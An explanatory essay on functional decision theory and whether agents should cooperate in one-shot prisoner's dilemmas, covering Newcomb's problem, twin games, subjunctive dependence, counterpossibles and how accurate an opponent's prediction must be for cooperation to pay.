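# Functional Decision Theory and One-Shot Cooperation When Prediction Is Imperfect

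## The one-shot prisoner's dilemma and three theories of choice

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice that Yudkowsky and Soares set out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). It treats a person's decision as the result of a procedure, much as a sum is the result of a calculation. The same procedure may also be running in someone who thinks as she does, or in someone's accurate model of her. Her decision then bears on what happens there too, even though no signal passes between them.

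In the prisoner's dilemma, two people would both gain by cooperating, but each has a reason to defect. According to textbook game theory, two rational people who play the game once will both defect. If FDT is right, they may both cooperate when they can predict each other well enough.

### The game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which was studying game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy. Albert Tucker added the name "prisoner's dilemma" and the story of two prisoners who must each confess or keep quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives another story with the same structure. Bill owns a blue cap and would prefer a red one, while Rose owns a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Both prefer two caps to one, and any cap to none. Each must decide whether to give their cap to the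 other without knowing what the other will do. Giving it away is cooperating, and keeping it is defecting.

Bill does best if he keeps his cap and gets Rose's as well. Game theorists write T, for temptation, for this payoff. An exchange gives him R, the reward. If both keep their caps he has P, the punishment, and if he gives his away for nothing he has S, the sucker's payoff. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T is above R, R above P and P above S for both players. The numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0 will serve as a running example, with Bill's payoff first in each cell:

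| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

With these payoffs, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. The payoffs cover everything the players care about. If Bill enjoys Rose's pleasure in a new cap, his payoffs already include that enjoyment, and if he enjoys it enough, he is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

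If Rose gives her cap away, Bill gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If she keeps it, he gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. He gets 1 more by defecting either way, so defection *dominates* cooperation. To reason this way, Bill needs to know only his own payoffs, not what Rose wants or how intelligent she is. Rose can reason the same way, so they each end up with 1 when they could each have had 2. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

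Let q be the probability that Rose cooperates. Bill's expected payoff is 2q if he cooperates and 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, if he defects, so defecting is better by 1 for any value of q. But using the same q in both cases assumes that Rose is exactly as likely to cooperate if Bill cooperates as she is if he defects. The dispute over FDT is largely about when an agent may drop that assumption.

Cooperation can be made worthwhile without changing the theory of choice. The best-known way is to repeat the game. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld 2023) describes a "grim trigger" player, who cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Against such a player, defecting in the running example earns 3 now and 1 in every later round, while steady cooperation earns 2 each round. Cooperation is therefore at least as good if the player values each round at least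 half as much as the one before. Reputation has a similar effect when third parties hear about a defection and hold it against the defector. An enforceable contract changes the payoffs directly. If a court fined every defector 2, the payoffs for defecting would fall from 3 and 1 to 1 and −1, and cooperation would dominate.

In all of these cases defection has bad effects later on, and since every theory of choice discussed here takes effects into account, they would all recommend cooperation. To separate the theories, the players have to meet only once, with no audience, no later repercussions and no one to enforce a promise. Such games can also arise outside philosophy. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of nuclear war, which no one expects to be repeated.

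### Playing against a twin

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a version in which the other player is the agent's psychological twin. The two reason the same way from the same considerations, and both know it. They choose in separate rooms and cannot communicate. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator receives nothing. The dollars stand for how much the agent values each outcome. Defecting is therefore worth an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does, and the dominance argument seems to hold as before.

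Everyone agrees, however, that dominance arguments sometimes fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that she may as well not study. Her argument fails because whether she passes depends on whether she studies. Dominance reasoning is reliable only when the circumstances do not depend on the act. Philosophers disagree about which kind of dependence counts.

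Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed everything the act does not cause. The agent's choice cannot affect her twin, who is in another room, so the probability that the twin cooperates is the same whether the agent cooperates or defects. A CDT agent therefore defects, because defecting has the higher expected payoff. Her twin does the same, and each leaves with $1,000. A defender of CDT will agree that cooperating would be strong evidence that the twin had cooperated too, but will add that a rational agent tries to bring about good outcomes rather than to produce evidence of them.

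According to *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent should choose the act she would most like to learn she had done. She treats her own choice as evidence about her twin's, so she calculates her prospects from the probability that the twin cooperates given that she cooperates, and the probability that the twin cooperates given that she defects. For a perfect twin, these probabilities are 1 and 0. She expects a million dollars if she cooperates and a thousand if she defects, so she cooperates.

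An agent who follows FDT also cooperates, but for a different reason. Under FDT, she chooses the output of her decision procedure that gives the best result, counting everything that depends on that output. She recognises that she and her twin are going through the same reasoning, so its conclusion determines whether both cooperate or both defect. She prefers that both cooperate, so she cooperates.

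EDT and FDT agree here, but they differ when a correlation has nothing to do with how the agent decides. Suppose, contrary to fact, that smoking is harmless and that some people have a lesion that causes both a love of smoking and cancer. On the standard form of EDT, an agent who would enjoy smoking should still abstain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, because her choice can't change whether she has the lesion, and the lesion doesn't depend on anyone's model of her reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares want a theory that takes account of correlations with twins and predictors but ignores those with lesions, and they argue that neither of the older theories does both.

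The causal decision theorist still has a good reply about the twins. If the twin cooperates, the agent gets $1,000,000 by cooperating and $1,001,000 by defecting. If the twin defects, she gets nothing by cooperating and $1,000 by defecting. Defecting earns $1,000 more either way. To an FDT agent, these comparisons involve something impossible, since they require one course of reasoning to reach two different conclusions. Both sides have the arithmetic right, but they disagree about which hypothetical situations an agent should compare when she decides, and calculating payoffs will not settle that.

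Exact twins are rare among people, but Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that programs are routinely copied, so an AI agent could well meet a copy or near-copy of itself. This is one reason the example remains in use. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents it as a game in which an AI agent has conclusive proof that its opponent is a perfect copy of itself.

### Newcomb's problem

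The argument about twins closely resembles an older one. In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle that he credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

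The argument for taking both boxes is again dominance. The million is already there or it isn't, and the second box adds $1,000 either way. The argument for taking one box is the predictor's reliability. If her predictions are 99% reliable for both choices, an agent who takes one box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, while an agent who takes both can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. CDT favours taking both boxes, while EDT and FDT favour taking one.

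Professional philosophers are divided on Newcomb's problem. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, 39% of the 1,071 respondents who knew the problem and did not skip it were two-boxers, 31% were one-boxers, and another 31% gave some other answer. One-boxers often point out that they end up rich. Two-boxers usually reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality, and that the reward does not make one-boxers rational. They can also accept that it would be wise to become a one-boxer before the predictor makes her prediction, while holding that taking one box is a mistake once the boxes are in place.

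Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner may take a thousand dollars that he can see in front of him, and each receives a million if and only if the *other* prisoner leaves his thousand alone. These are the payoffs of the twin dilemma, with taking the thousand as defection. Nothing a prisoner does now can affect whether he gets the million. Newcomb's agent is in the same position. The only apparent difference is that her million depends on a prediction rather than on another person's choice.

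Lewis removes that difference in stages. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. Nor does anyone have to believe or announce a prediction, as long as some process takes place whose outcome *could* ground one. One obvious process is to put a replica of the agent in the same predicament and see what it does. The other prisoner is the most readily available replica, since he is in the same predicament. He may be a poor replica, but Lewis shows that, with these payoffs, a process only slightly more accurate than a coin toss is enough for the two conceptions of rationality to conflict.

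This argument is about structure and favours neither side. Lewis thought it rational to take the thousand, and to defect, however alike the two prisoners might be. Some philosophers deny that the puzzles match so closely; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Hurley and Bermúdez. One reason for doubt is that a player who is certain her twin will match her has only two outcomes to consider, and it is debatable whether a game with two possible outcomes is still a prisoner's dilemma. Another difference will matter more for what follows. Newcomb's predictor has no stake in the outcome and no difficult decision of her own, while the other prisoner has both and may be trying to predict the agent as she tries to predict him.

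### Superrationality

The idea that people who reason alike should cooperate is older than FDT. Hofstadter defended it in a June 1983 magazine column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), by comparing it to arithmetic. Two schoolchildren at opposite ends of a country who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, and there is nothing magical about the agreement. He argued that if reason also dictates an answer to the prisoner's dilemma, it must dictate the same answer to every rational player. They will then all cooperate or all defect, and each prefers that they all cooperate. Hofstadter called people *superrational* if they reason this way and count on one another to do so.

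He tried the idea on twenty friends, each of whom made a single choice that applied against all nineteen others, for payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0. He told them not to confer or expect to share the money later. Universal cooperation would have earned each of them $57, and universal defection $19. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each. Even the cooperators disappointed him. One had tossed a coin, and another did not want an international journal to record him as a defector, although the game was designed to exclude concerns about reputation.

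Hofstadter's argument requires more than FDT does: reason must lead to a single answer, and the players must rely on each other to find it. An FDT agent can accept that intelligent people reason in different ways. She has reason to cooperate only if this particular opponent's choice depends on the procedure she uses to make her own. Most of Hofstadter's friends seem to have treated their choices as independent.

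Hofstadter also saw how easily mutual reliance can fail. In a related game, which he credited to the mathematician Bob Wolf, each of twenty people can press a button for a sure $100, or refrain and receive $1,000 provided that nobody presses. A player may worry that someone will waver, even though refraining looks like the obvious choice. By worrying, she is already wavering herself, and she can infer that the others are too. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and thought that clever players would succumb to it faster than slow ones.

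The twin dilemma stipulates that the two players think alike and know it. Real opponents may share only some of an agent's reasoning, or predict her choices well most of the time but not always. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an imperfect model weakens the dependence between prediction and choice without eliminating it. This raises the question of how much of the argument for cooperation remains when the other player is neither a copy nor a perfect predictor.

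## How functional decision theory recommends cooperation

Whether an FDT agent should cooperate depends on how the other player's choice is related to her own decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relevant relation *subjunctive dependence* and explain it by comparing agents and predictors to calculators.

### Subjunctive dependence

If two calculators on opposite sides of the globe are both adding 6288 and 1048, and one displays 7336, an onlooker can be nearly sure that the other does too. The calculators may differ in design, and no signal passes between them. They agree because they compute the same function on the same input. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function.

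The onlooker can't be completely sure, because she may have misread the display or a cosmic ray may have disturbed one of the circuits. But one display is still good evidence of what the other shows.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this agreement doesn't depend on the calculators having a common cause. All calculators on Earth share some history, but humans and distant aliens could discover arithmetic independently and build calculators that agree. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) likewise describe the results as identical for logical rather than causal reasons.

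Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. Suppose a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator there displays. Her note depends causally on the display, and it also depends subjunctively on the calculator's output, because she would have written something else if the output had been different. A coincidental match involves no such dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other or on anything both calculators compute. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

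Newcomb's predictor resembles the second calculator. She has some representation of the agent, such as a mental picture, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation, and bases her prediction on its output. If the representation is accurate, its output matches the agent's choice for the same reason the two calculators' displays match. Philosophers dispute whether this is also true of predictors who use cruder evidence.

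### Correlations that FDT ignores

The smoking lesion is meant to be like the pink calculators case. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99% of people with the lesion develop fatal lung cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and survival at $1,000,000. In their simplest model, everyone who smokes has the lesion and no one who refrains has it.

An agent who applies EDT in its simple form therefore expects 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, if she refrains. If she smokes, she expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. These are the same figures as in Newcomb's problem, with "refrain" in place of "take one box". Her probabilities are also the same, so she cannot treat the two problems differently.

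An FDT agent treats a good predictor's forecast differently from the smoking lesion, because the forecast depends on the output of her decision procedure and the lesion does not. She therefore holds her risk of cancer fixed when deciding whether to smoke, and she smokes.

The example has a well-known weakness. According to the philosopher Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", an agent who notices her own desire to smoke already has any evidence about the lesion that smoking could give her. Once she accounts for this, EDT also allows her to smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and recommend that philosophers abandon the example. They make the same point with a case in which self-knowledge doesn't help.

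An agent's house is rumoured to have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and considers sending her a letter to ask for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will refuse. The agent receives the letter, in which the predictor explains all this. She can then infer that her house is sound if she pays and that it has termites if she refuses. An EDT agent pays, even if she knows her own mind perfectly, because losing $1,000 is better news than losing $1,000,000.

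In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares explains how an FDT agent would reason about whether to pay. Let p be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. If her procedure outputs "pay", she loses $1,000,000 with probability p, when no letter comes, and $1,000 with probability 1 − p. If it outputs "refuse", she loses $1,000,000 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Her procedure affects when letters arrive but not p, so she refuses. A CDT agent also refuses, because paying has no good effects.

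### The three rules

All three theories tell an agent to weight the value of each possible result by its probability, add up the products and choose the option with the highest total. They differ over which probabilities to use. *Cheating Death in Damascus* puts them into a common notation, slightly simplified here:

- EDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)
- CDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(Act = a)) × u(a, s)
- FDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) × u(a, s)

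In each line, a is the option under consideration and s is a possible state of the world, such as the opaque box being full. The term u(a, s) is how much the agent values the outcome of doing a in state s. P stands for her probabilities, and Σ means that she adds up the products for every state to get the total, U(a).

For EDT, P(s | a) is the probability of s given that she does a. It reflects everything she could infer about s from learning that she had done a, whatever the connection between them.

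The "do" in the other two lines comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It stands for an intervention on a graph, which is a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows that show what influences what. To intervene on a variable, the agent sets it to a chosen value, follows the arrows outwards from it, and recalculates every variable she reaches. She leaves all the others unchanged.

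Suppose an agent can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Someone who learned that she took the $1 might guess that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby buying $1 bills for $1,000. Conditioning on her act therefore makes such a stranger more probable. But intervening to set her act to "take the $1" does not make a stranger appear, so she ends up with $99 less than she could have had. CDT and FDT agents both reason by intervening rather than conditioning.

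A CDT agent intervenes on Act, the variable for what she physically does, while an FDT agent intervenes on FDT(P, G), the variable for the output of her own procedure when it runs on her probabilities P and her graph G. The formula refers to itself because FDT(P, G) stands for the result of the calculation in which it appears. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that this is harmless because the agent needs only a name for that result and does not have to know it in advance.

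The three theories give an act the same total if everything correlated with the act is an effect of it. The totals differ when something the act doesn't cause also varies with the agent's choice, as a predictor's forecast does.

### Newcomb's problem, step by step

An FDT agent's graph has to show logical connections as well as causal ones. In the graph for Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the output of her decision procedure to her act, and another runs from that output to the prediction. The prediction determines what is in the opaque box, and the box's contents and her act together determine her payoff.

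The graph must also account for the predictor's errors. Yudkowsky and Soares add a variable for whether the predictor is accurate on this occasion, which she is with probability 0.99, and draw an arrow from it to the prediction. The prediction matches the output of the agent's procedure if she is accurate and is the opposite if she is not. One variable is enough because the predictor is equally reliable for both choices.

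The agent now sets the output to "one box" and follows the arrows, and then does the same for "both boxes":

| | Output: one box | Output: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate (0.99)** | Box full: $1,000,000 | Box empty: $1,000 |
| **Inaccurate (0.01)** | Box empty: $0 | Box full: $1,001,000 |
| **Expected payoff** | $990,000 | $11,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows functional decision theory takes one box. Her decision procedure doesn't affect the predictor's accuracy, so when she compares her two options, the accuracy stays at 0.99 while the prediction changes.

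A CDT agent instead holds the contents of the box fixed when she intervenes on her act. In her graph, an earlier predisposition influences both her act and the prediction, but her act directly affects only the payoff. She therefore imagines that if she chose differently, an accurate prediction would become inaccurate. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as CDT's basic mistake and compare it to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336.

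An FDT agent who has followed this reasoning is 99% sure that the box is full, so someone might object that she should take the extra $1,000 too. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she is sure only because she expects her procedure to output "one box". When she considers taking both, she has to suppose that the procedure had a different output, in which case the box would probably be empty. She does not believe that her choice sends a signal back in time.

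They make a similar reply to the dominance argument. One option dominates another if switching to it is sometimes better and never worse *while other things stay fixed*, and the theories differ on what stays fixed. Taking both boxes dominates if the prediction is held fixed, but switching to both boxes makes the agent worse off if the link between her procedure and the prediction is held fixed instead. The dominance argument for two-boxing therefore restates CDT and gives it no independent support. A dominance argument for FDT would have the same problem, so Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to compare theories by how well their followers tend to do. A two-boxer who thinks that the predictor rewards irrationality will not accept that test.

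### The twin dilemma, step by step

In the graph for the twin dilemma, arrows run from the output of the procedure to both the agent's act and her twin's. Setting the output to "cooperate" gives her $1,000,000 and setting it to "defect" gives her $1,000, so she cooperates. She would do so even if she didn't care about her twin's welfare.

Modeling an imperfect twin, like modeling an imperfect predictor, requires a source of error. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) consider an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. In their graph, the opponent's act depends on both the agent's procedure and a random variable. They use the same payoffs as the running example. If the agent's procedure leads her to cooperate, she can expect 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0, or 1.6. If it leads her to defect, she can expect 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3, or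 1.4. Cooperation is still better, but by 0.2 points rather than the 1 point it gains with a perfect twin.

The same reasoning applies to groups. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ten people who can each pay $1,000 to vote, and who will each receive $1,000,000 if all ten do. If the ten know that they are all CDT agents, none of them pays unless already convinced that the other nine will. Ten FDT agents who know that they reason alike all vote, and each gains $999,000.

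Soares says in MIRI's exchange that two FDT agents who meet in a single prisoner's dilemma will cooperate. That is right if their situations are alike, but following the same theory is not enough by itself. An FDT agent intervenes on the output of her procedure *for her own inputs*. If another FDT agent has different beliefs, different goals or a different picture of the game, he is running the procedure on different inputs and may get a different output. She then needs an account of how far similar calculations vary together, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that no full theory of this kind exists.

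### Choosing policies

The formulas above compare single acts. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that compares *policies*. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each thing the agent might observe. The agent finds the best policy, then takes the action it assigns to what she has observed. As far as they can tell, the difference matters only in problems with several agents.

Soares and Fallenstein use a blackmail case to argue for choosing policies rather than individual acts. A researcher who can predict a wealthy AI system's behavior has written a virus that, once released, will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the system pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the system will pay. Once the virus is out, a system that compares acts by their effects pays to avoid the larger loss, but a system whose policy is to refuse never faces the demand.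 Soares and Fallenstein also argue more generally that a chooser of policies can match anyone who always does whatever looks best after observing, because she can adopt that as her policy, and she can also adopt policies that such a person can't.

The FDT formula already handles this kind of blackmail, since an FDT agent who receives a demand intervenes on her procedure's output *for that observation* and takes account of what the blackmailer would have predicted. She needs to consider whole policies when the right response to one observation depends on the response to another. Suppose two copies of an agent are in separate rooms labelled 1 and 2. Each can press button A or button B, and they win only if they press different buttons. A copy who sees the label 1 and considers only her own output has no reason to prefer either button. If she considers whole policies, she can pick "A for label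 1, B for label 2", provided that both copies break ties between equally good policies in the same way.

The same need arises when one party reacts to how the other would react. Suppose that Bill, from the game with the caps, will see what Rose does before he chooses, and that Rose can predict his policy perfectly and does what is best for her in the light of it. Bill has four policies, and with the payoffs of the running example they lead to these results:

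| Bill's policy | What Rose does | Bill's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate whatever Rose does | Defects | 0 |
| Defect whatever Rose does | Defects | 1 |
| Do the same as Rose | Cooperates | 2 |
| Do the opposite of Rose | Defects | 0 |

Bill does best if he does the same as Rose. His willingness to cooperate if she does helps him only because he would also defect if she defected. If he would cooperate whatever she did, Rose would take his cap and keep her own. He therefore has to settle what he would do if she defected before he can work out the value of cooperating after she cooperates.

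Several parts of this approach are older than FDT. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1994 that agents should make decisions by choosing overall policies. Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) includes a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where FDT agents still take only one. Wei Dai proposed what became *updateless decision theory* in a 2009 post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, partly because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would soon publish his own *timeless decision theory*, which appeared in 2010. Soares and Fallenstein credit Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with independently discovering that an agent should vary the output of her algorithm instead of her physical act.

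Dai's theory is "updateless" because the agent chooses her policy before taking her observations into account. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister (2011) writes the calculation as EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), where f is a policy, E is a possible course of events, U(E) is its value, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f. The agent finds the policy with the highest EU(f) and only then applies it to what she has observed.

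### Supposing the impossible

To work out what defecting would be worth, an agent using FDT must suppose that her decision procedure outputs "defect" in her present situation. If the procedure is a fixed function whose output for that situation is "cooperate", this is mathematically impossible, just as it is impossible for 6288 + 1048 not to equal 7336. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a *counterpossible*. FDT's proponents Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning its main drawback compared with CDT.

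Ordinary logic cannot tell us what would happen if a program made a choice it provably does not make, because everything follows from a contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein show that this causes a problem for a version of updateless decision theory that searches for proofs of the form "if the agent adopts this policy, she gets this outcome". The search starts with the best outcome and stops at the first policy that provably leads to it. Suppose the policies High, Medium and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and the search is assessing a simple program that always chooses Low. Because the program provably does not choose Medium, it is trivially provable that if it chooses Medium, it gets 3. The search may therefore select Medium as the best policy, though Medium actually yields 2.

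The search avoids this mistake when it examines itself. If it could prove that it would not choose some policy, it could also prove that the policy leads to the best outcome. It would then choose that policy, contradicting the first proof. But the method works only if some policy *provably* leads to a good outcome, and there may be no such proof when outcomes depend on chance, as they do with a predictor who is sometimes wrong.

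Yudkowsky and Soares considered avoiding impossible suppositions by having the agent ask what would happen if she used a different procedure. But the predictor has modelled the procedure she actually uses. To keep the prediction in line with her choice, she must imagine that every model of her actual procedure behaves as if that procedure had a different output, which is the supposition she was trying to avoid.

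Kocurek offers a more promising solution in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, although he is a causal decision theorist. He distinguishes between supposing that a particular function had a different output and supposing that *whatever procedure I use* had a different output. The second supposition is possible, since a person could have used another procedure, and it is the natural one for most people, who do not know exactly which procedure they use. The problem remains for an agent who is certain of her own procedure, as an AI system with access to its source code might be. For those cases, Kocurek points to several existing accounts of counterpossibles. Some use impossible worlds, and others extend causal graphs to cover facts that could not have been otherwise. He thinks the problem is solvable but leaves open which solution is best.

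Proponents also say that rival theories have a similar problem. Soares argues in MIRI's exchange that any deterministic agent will take only one of her options, so she has to imagine something impossible whenever she considers the others. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the same puzzle for an agent who chooses between two piles of money and knows everything about the world, including which pile she will take. The older theories also lack a settled formal language. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) proposes new definitions of EDT and CDT to make them easier to compare.

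The difficulty is even greater for FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that Pearl worked out how to infer causal connections from observation and experiment, but that nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence in general. An FDT agent therefore has to start with a graph that already shows which things depend on her procedure. Soares and Fallenstein ask how she can recognise her own algorithm when it is disguised or written in another programming language. They find it even harder to say how her choice bears on someone who has only a rough model of her.

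The graph is easy to draw when the players are exact twins. If the other player reasons only somewhat like the agent, the agent can use the theory to work out what follows from a given degree of dependence, but she must estimate that degree in some other way.

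## How accurate a prediction has to be

In the cap game, Bill assumed that Rose would cooperate with the same probability q whether he gave his cap away or kept it. Suppose instead that she cooperates with probability q₁ if he cooperates and q₂ if he defects. He then expects q₁R + (1 − q₁)S from cooperating and q₂T + (1 − q₂)P from defecting, and he should cooperate if the first is higher.

EDT and FDT agents can both use this rule, but they may use different values for q₁ and q₂ because FDT agents ignore some correlations that EDT agents count. The calculations below take these values as given and do not settle which correlations an FDT agent may count.

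### The threshold

The rule becomes simpler when cooperating has a fixed cost c to the player who does it and gives the other player a fixed benefit b. In the running example, c is 1 and b is 2. In the twin dilemma, c is $1,000 and b is $1,000,000. Bill gets P if nobody cooperates, loses c if he cooperates, and gains b if Rose does. He therefore expects P − c + q₁b if he cooperates and P + q₂b if he defects. Cooperating is better when

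q₁ − q₂ > c/b

The left-hand side is the *sensitivity* of Rose's choice to Bill's, or how much more likely she is to cooperate if he cooperates than if he defects. Cooperating is like paying c for a ticket in a lottery with a prize of b, which Bill might win even without a ticket. The ticket is worth buying only if it raises his chance of winning by more than c/b. In the running example, the ticket costs half as much as the prize, so it has to raise his chance by more than 50 percentage points.

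Suppose that Rose makes whichever choice she predicts Bill will make, and that her predictions have accuracy a whether he cooperates or defects. Then q₁ is a, q₂ is 1 − a, and the sensitivity is 2a − 1. Bill should cooperate if a is greater than 1/2 + c/(2b), which is 75% in the running example. This is why it was worth cooperating with the opponent in Soares and Fallenstein's example, who matched the agent 80% of the time. At 70% accuracy, Bill would expect 1.4 from cooperating and 1.6 from defecting.

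The psychologists Fischer and Savranevski (2023), in *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation*, give a formula that also covers games without a fixed cost and benefit. A player should cooperate if the probability that both players choose alike is greater than (T − S) / (T − S + R − P). In any prisoner's dilemma this lies between 50% and 100%. It gives these thresholds for three sets of payoffs that have already come up:

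| Payoffs T, R, P, S | Accuracy needed | Sensitivity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 (running example) | 75% | 0.5 |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 (Hofstadter's game) | 71.4% | 0.43 |
| $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000, $0 (twin dilemma) | 50.05% | 0.001 |

In Hofstadter's game, Bill gives up 2 by cooperating if Rose cooperates but only 1 if she defects, so the sensitivity he needs depends on how likely she is to cooperate. It must be above 1/3 if she is certain to defect against a defector, and above 1/2 if she is certain to cooperate with a cooperator. The figure of 0.43 in the table applies when her errors are symmetric.

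### Why the payoffs move the threshold so far

With a fixed cost and benefit, the required accuracy depends only on the ratio of c to b. If every payoff in the running example were a million times larger, Bill would still need 75% accuracy, so large stakes alone do not make cooperation easier to justify. He needs less accuracy when the benefit grows relative to the cost. If b is only 1.1 times c, he needs more than 95%. If b is ten times c, 55% is enough, and in the twin dilemma, where b is a thousand times c, Rose needs only slightly more than 50%.

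Small changes to a story can therefore change how accurate the prediction has to be. The essay *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a threshold of 75% for prison terms of 0, 1, 2 and 3 years, and notes that the number depends on the exact terms and on how bad each further year is for the prisoner. In the essay's own story, the longest term is four years instead of three, which raises the threshold to 80%.

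Lewis obtained the figure of 50.05% by the same reasoning. He wrote the threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand dollars divided by the value of the million. He added that r is somewhat higher for someone who values each extra dollar less than the one before. If a million dollars is worth only a hundred times as much to Bill as a thousand, his threshold is about 50.5%.

A threshold this low is easy to meet, but confirming that it has been met takes a lot of data. To establish from past games that the probability that people cooperate is 0.001 higher with cooperators than with defectors, an observer would need records of roughly two million players of each kind. A few dozen games would be enough to detect a difference of 0.5. In the twin dilemma, an agent can therefore rarely measure whether the other player is sensitive enough, and has to rely on an argument for why their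 choices would be linked.

### Accuracy without sensitivity

The formula 2a − 1 holds only if Rose is equally reliable about both choices and acts on what she predicts. Otherwise, accuracy can be a poor measure of sensitivity.

Soares gives an extreme case in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, where an FDT agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. She can predict the rock's move perfectly, but it will be the same whatever she does, so q₁ and q₂ are both 1 and the sensitivity is zero. She defects, which gets her 3 instead of 2 in the running example. She also takes both boxes if someone has put a million dollars in the opaque one without trying to predict her. Soares uses these cases to correct the impression that FDT agents cooperate because they are friendly to one another by nature, when they actually do so because it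 gets them more of what they want.

Rose's predictions of Bill can also be accurate without being sensitive. Suppose that 90% of people defect and that Rose simply predicts "defect" every time. She is right about 90% of people, but she would have made the same prediction about Bill if he had been a cooperator. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, traces this point to the philosopher Isaac Levi, who observed in 1975 that a predictor can have a high overall success rate without being reliable about each choice separately. The table compares three ways of predicting people in this population, assuming that Rose cooperates with those she expects to cooperate:

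| Rose's method | Right about cooperators | Right about defectors | Right overall | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict "defect" for everyone | 0% | 100% | 90% | 0 |
| Predict "defect" for 90% of people, picked at random | 10% | 90% | 82% | 0 |
| Study each person, with symmetric errors | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.6 |

The third method has the lowest overall accuracy, but only it gives Bill a reason to cooperate. Lewis avoided this problem by averaging the predictor's reliability for each choice, without weighting by how common the choices are. His average is 50% for the first two methods and 80% for the third.

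A predictor can be accurate enough on average and still be wrong about most one-boxers. Neal imagines one who correctly predicts only 20% of one-boxers but 90% of two-boxers. The average is 55%, well above Lewis's threshold. An agent who takes only the opaque box has a 20% chance of a million dollars, for an expected value of $200,000. If she takes both boxes, she has a 10% chance of the million plus a certain thousand, for an expected value of $101,000. The rule therefore favours taking one box, even though she will probably get nothing. Neal suspects that some professed one-boxers would be reluctant to take only one box here, and that people would find it easier to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with the same numbers.

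A single number for how "similar" two players are can be just as misleading. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) studies how AI language models play when they receive a score for their similarity to the other player. In the paper's mathematical model, the score is the probability that if one player switched strategies, the other would make the same switch rather than carry on as before. The score therefore equals the sensitivity, and mutual cooperation becomes the only stable outcome of its kind once the score exceeds 1/2.

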